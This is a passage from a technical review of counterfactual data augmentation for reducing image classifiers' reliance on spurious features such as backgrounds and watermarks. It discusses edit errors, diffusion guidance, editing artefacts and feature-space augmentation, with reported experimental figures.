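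Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of edit a picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. This reduced the effect on cartons to 10 points, compared with 18 for a single layer trained on all the edits. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has identified and can edit. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that evaluations, too, usually confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts.

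### Edits that damage the core feature

An edit meant to preserve the label sometimes changes the bird by mistake. Alavi simulated this by pasting a bird of the other class into some of the edited pictures while keeping the old label. When the edits randomised the background but left the watermark unchanged, such errors in 5% of the pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The watermark disagrees with the label in 10% of the pictures. If the bird disagrees with the label more often than that, the watermark becomes the more reliable signal, so the linear model predicts a breaking point at 10%. The actual breaking point was lower. One class made up only 21% of the pictures, and after seeing the results, Alavi added this imbalance to the model, which lowered the prediction to 3%. With both shortcuts randomised, the corrected prediction was 21%.

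Alavi inspects a sample of each type of edit to check for errors. All 50 sampled bird swaps were wrong, so the method discarded that type. Occasional errors are harder to catch, because if 5% of edits are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain only about two or three of them. A faithful attribution map of the retrained classifier would highlight the watermark, but it could not show that mislabelled edits caused the classifier to rely on it.

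### Generators that have learned the correlation

An image generator trained on biased photographs learns what pictures with a given label usually look like, including their backgrounds. Guidance, a common way to make diffusion models follow a request, can make this worse. At each step the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the request $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

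$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

A strength $\omega$ above 1 pushes the picture towards whatever makes the request more probable. In the linear model from the theory section, the log-odds of "waterbird" are $2x_r + 8x_s$, so the direction that increases them fastest changes the background ($x_s$) four times as much as the bird ($x_r$).

In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) report preliminary experiments in which editing a person's smile in a portrait sometimes also removed hair or glasses. To prevent this, they gave the generator more attributes as inputs (male, bald, wearing lipstick, wearing a hat) and kept these fixed during the edit. This requires someone to know and label the attributes involved. They mention the lost hair only as an observation, so it is unclear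 how much the extra inputs helped.

Guidance creates a trade-off between making the requested change and preserving the original face. For edits that added or removed glasses, raising the guidance strength to 3 improved a detector's score for the requested change from 94.1 to 99.3, but the perceptual distance from the original face grew from 0.119 to 0.197. Giving the generator a fixed summary of the face reduced that distance to 0.107, with a detector score of 97.7. The method was also tested on mammograms, where classifiers can use skin markers as a shortcut for cancer. It removed about 95% of triangular markers and 92% of circular ones, but these rates do not measure whether the tissue stayed the same.

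*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) measures how far generated samples are from the true distribution when the requested combination of label and attributes is extremely rare in the training data. On a simple synthetic dataset, guidance increased the median distance from 0.73 to 1.56. On a more complicated spiral, it reduced the distance from 4.79 to 4.08, so guidance does not always make samples of rare combinations worse.

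Their correction fine-tunes an existing model towards the target

$$\hat\epsilon + w\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\hat\epsilon$ the old model's estimate. The weight $w$ is the label's overall frequency divided by its frequency among examples with the same attributes. With equal classes and a 95% link, a duck on land would have a weight of 10 and a duck on water 0.53. The method caps weights at 1.9, however, because its guarantee requires them to stay below 2.

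The correction brought the median distances to 0.72 and 3.66. In a separate run, random weights also reduced the spiral's distance, from 4.57 to 4.23, so part of the gain may come from further training alone. Sakurai and Yamanishi then retrained classifiers with generated examples. On bar-exam records, the difference in false-positive rates between racial groups fell from 51 to 44 points, but duplicating the misclassified examples reduced it to about 31. On online comments, the generated examples narrowed the difference between comments with and without mentions of Black people, while duplication widened it. These were single runs on tabular data and text, and the correction remains untested on images.

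Edits can also fail to change the spurious feature. Alavi's method can propose its own edits and carry them out with an inpainting model. Few of these edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones moved it to the other type of background. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact ones.

Subtracting the original image from the edited one can show whether an edit changed too much or too little, which the classifier's attribution map cannot. Kumar and colleagues compute such difference maps for their X-rays. A difference map would reveal missing hair immediately, although a person still has to decide whether the change matters.

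### Traces of editing

Even a correct edit may leave marks that a classifier can use, like the blur and grey boxes described earlier. Last Layer Ensemble depends on such marks, because it has to recognise the kind of edit to decide how to weight its layers. Weighting the layers equally instead raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 10 to 36 points. An ordinary network's features must therefore contain enough information to distinguish the edits, though a repainted texture or an added watermark is also obvious to a person.

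Li and colleagues kept the training of this recogniser from shaping the network's other features. The supplement of *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that without this precaution, accuracy on UrbanCars images with both shortcuts mismatched fell from 90.8% to 89.6%. The drop was small, but these edits occurred in both classes, so their traces did not predict the label.

A model is more likely to learn traces of editing if only one class is edited. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) evaluates counterfactuals with a second classifier, trained on real images of one class and generated images of the other, so any trace of the generator predicts the label perfectly. Editing both classes does not help if the edits differ. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) removes objects by covering them with a grey box and adds objects by cutting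 them out along their outlines and pasting them in, so a network could learn that a grey box means the object is absent and pasted edges mean it is present.

Inpainting can leave semantically meaningful artifacts in an image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that an inpainting network added feathers and beaks when it was used to fill in the background around an isolated bird. The network had learned to fill holes based on the surrounding image, so it was poorly suited to generating a background from the object alone.

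Artefacts can also lower accuracy without acting as a shortcut. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes adding generator artefacts to real training photographs. Any amount reduced accuracy at distinguishing types of aircraft, but ImageNet accuracy fell only when the artefacts were strong.

One control is to put every training image through the same editor and choose the new background at random, so that the traces left by editing predict neither the label nor the background. Alavi's main experiments follow this design. Test photographs still lack these traces, so the network may be less accurate on them.

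Reliance tests need a similar control. Alavi's method first used harmless pixel changes as the baseline for judging edits, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another. When it used other placebo edits as the baseline, it flagged none.

An attribution map would probably not reveal that a model relies on traces of editing. In an edited training image, a grey box covers the place where the object was, so a map that highlights the box may look plausible. An ordinary test photograph has no box to highlight, even though the absence of one may influence the model's output. A placebo edit, which adds a similar box to the test photograph without covering the object, would reveal the dependence if it changed the output.

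### Shortcuts without a region of their own

Colour, texture and size belong to the object itself, but editors can change some of them. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) tested a network that alters small parts of an image before it reaches a classifier. When the colour of an added dot indicated the class, accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 28.5% without this correction. Recolouring the dot removed the shortcut, but it could not help when the dot's location indicated the class, because the dot stayed in place.

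Rasal and colleagues edited the slant of handwritten digits, another property of the whole shape. A separate classifier still recognised the original digit in 96.6% of images edited without guidance and 99.8% of those edited with strong guidance. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they knew how slant, thickness and digit were related.

Researchers can change an object's texture while keeping its shape, as Sauer and Geiger do with separate generators for shape and texture. Size is harder to edit because enlarging a picture of an ovarian follicle also enlarges its cells, so a network could still use cell size to distinguish a magnified small follicle from a naturally large one. Adding cells would be more realistic, but it could change the number of cell layers, which is the core feature.

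Someone also has to decide which features are core to each class. Colour, for example, helps to define a goldfinch but not a pickup truck. Alavi shows that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable, so the data alone cannot determine which feature is core.

In Alavi's automated version, a language model proposes possible shortcuts and discards those that describe the object itself, so many colour and texture shortcuts are never tested. It also failed on the CelebA portraits, where the shortcut is the person's sex. In one of three runs, the audit removed the edit that changed sex and kept edits for beards and an irrelevant attribute. The other two runs kept no edits. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

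As in the follicle case, an attribution map cannot show which of these properties a network uses.

### Edits to features instead of pixels

*Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) changes the network's internal features instead of the image, so it needs no masks or generators and leaves no editing traces. The last layer of a classifier receives a vector $h$ and computes a score $f_c(h) = w_c^\top h + b_c$ for each class $c$. The method considers copies of $h$ that keep the label $y$ but move towards the average features $\mu_c$ of another class, with some random variation.

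The method never has to generate these copies. As their number grows to infinity, the average loss has an upper bound that is easy to compute:

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\neq y}\exp\bigl[f_c(h)-f_y(h)+\phi_c\bigr]\Bigr), \qquad \phi_c \approx \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,d_c^\top \Sigma\, d_c + \lambda\,\alpha_c\, d_c^\top \mu_c,$$

where $d_c = w_c - w_y$, $\Sigma$ describes the random variation and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The first part of $\phi_c$ comes from the variation and the second from the movement towards class $c$. (Two smaller terms adjust for class size and for how poorly the image fits its own class.) With two classes, a lead of 2 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.13 if $\phi_c = 0$ and 0.31 if $\phi_c = 1$. The network therefore has to classify the image by a wider margin.

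The strength $\alpha_c$ depends on the angle between $h$ and $w_c$. If the features of a duck on land point towards "landbird", the method treats this as a spurious correlation and moves the copies further. But it also moves them further if the duck really does look like a landbird. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that learns the strengths from a separate dataset.

The average features of landbirds include their forest backgrounds as well as their bodies. In the linear model, moving every image equally towards the other class's average shrinks both features together, so the model still gives the background four times as much weight as the bird. Any reduction in reliance on the background has to come from treating some images differently from others, for example by giving more weight to images of ducks on land.

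Editing features instead of pixels makes the edits hard to inspect. A person can check whether a duck is still intact after its lake is replaced in a photograph, but not after a change to the long list of numbers that represents the photograph. Zhou and colleagues show pictures that correspond to some altered features, but turning features back into a picture can introduce new errors. An attribution map of the retrained network, if faithful, would show which parts of a photograph the network uses, but not which properties the augmentation changed. A reliance test could show whether the network still uses the lake, but it requires pixel edits.
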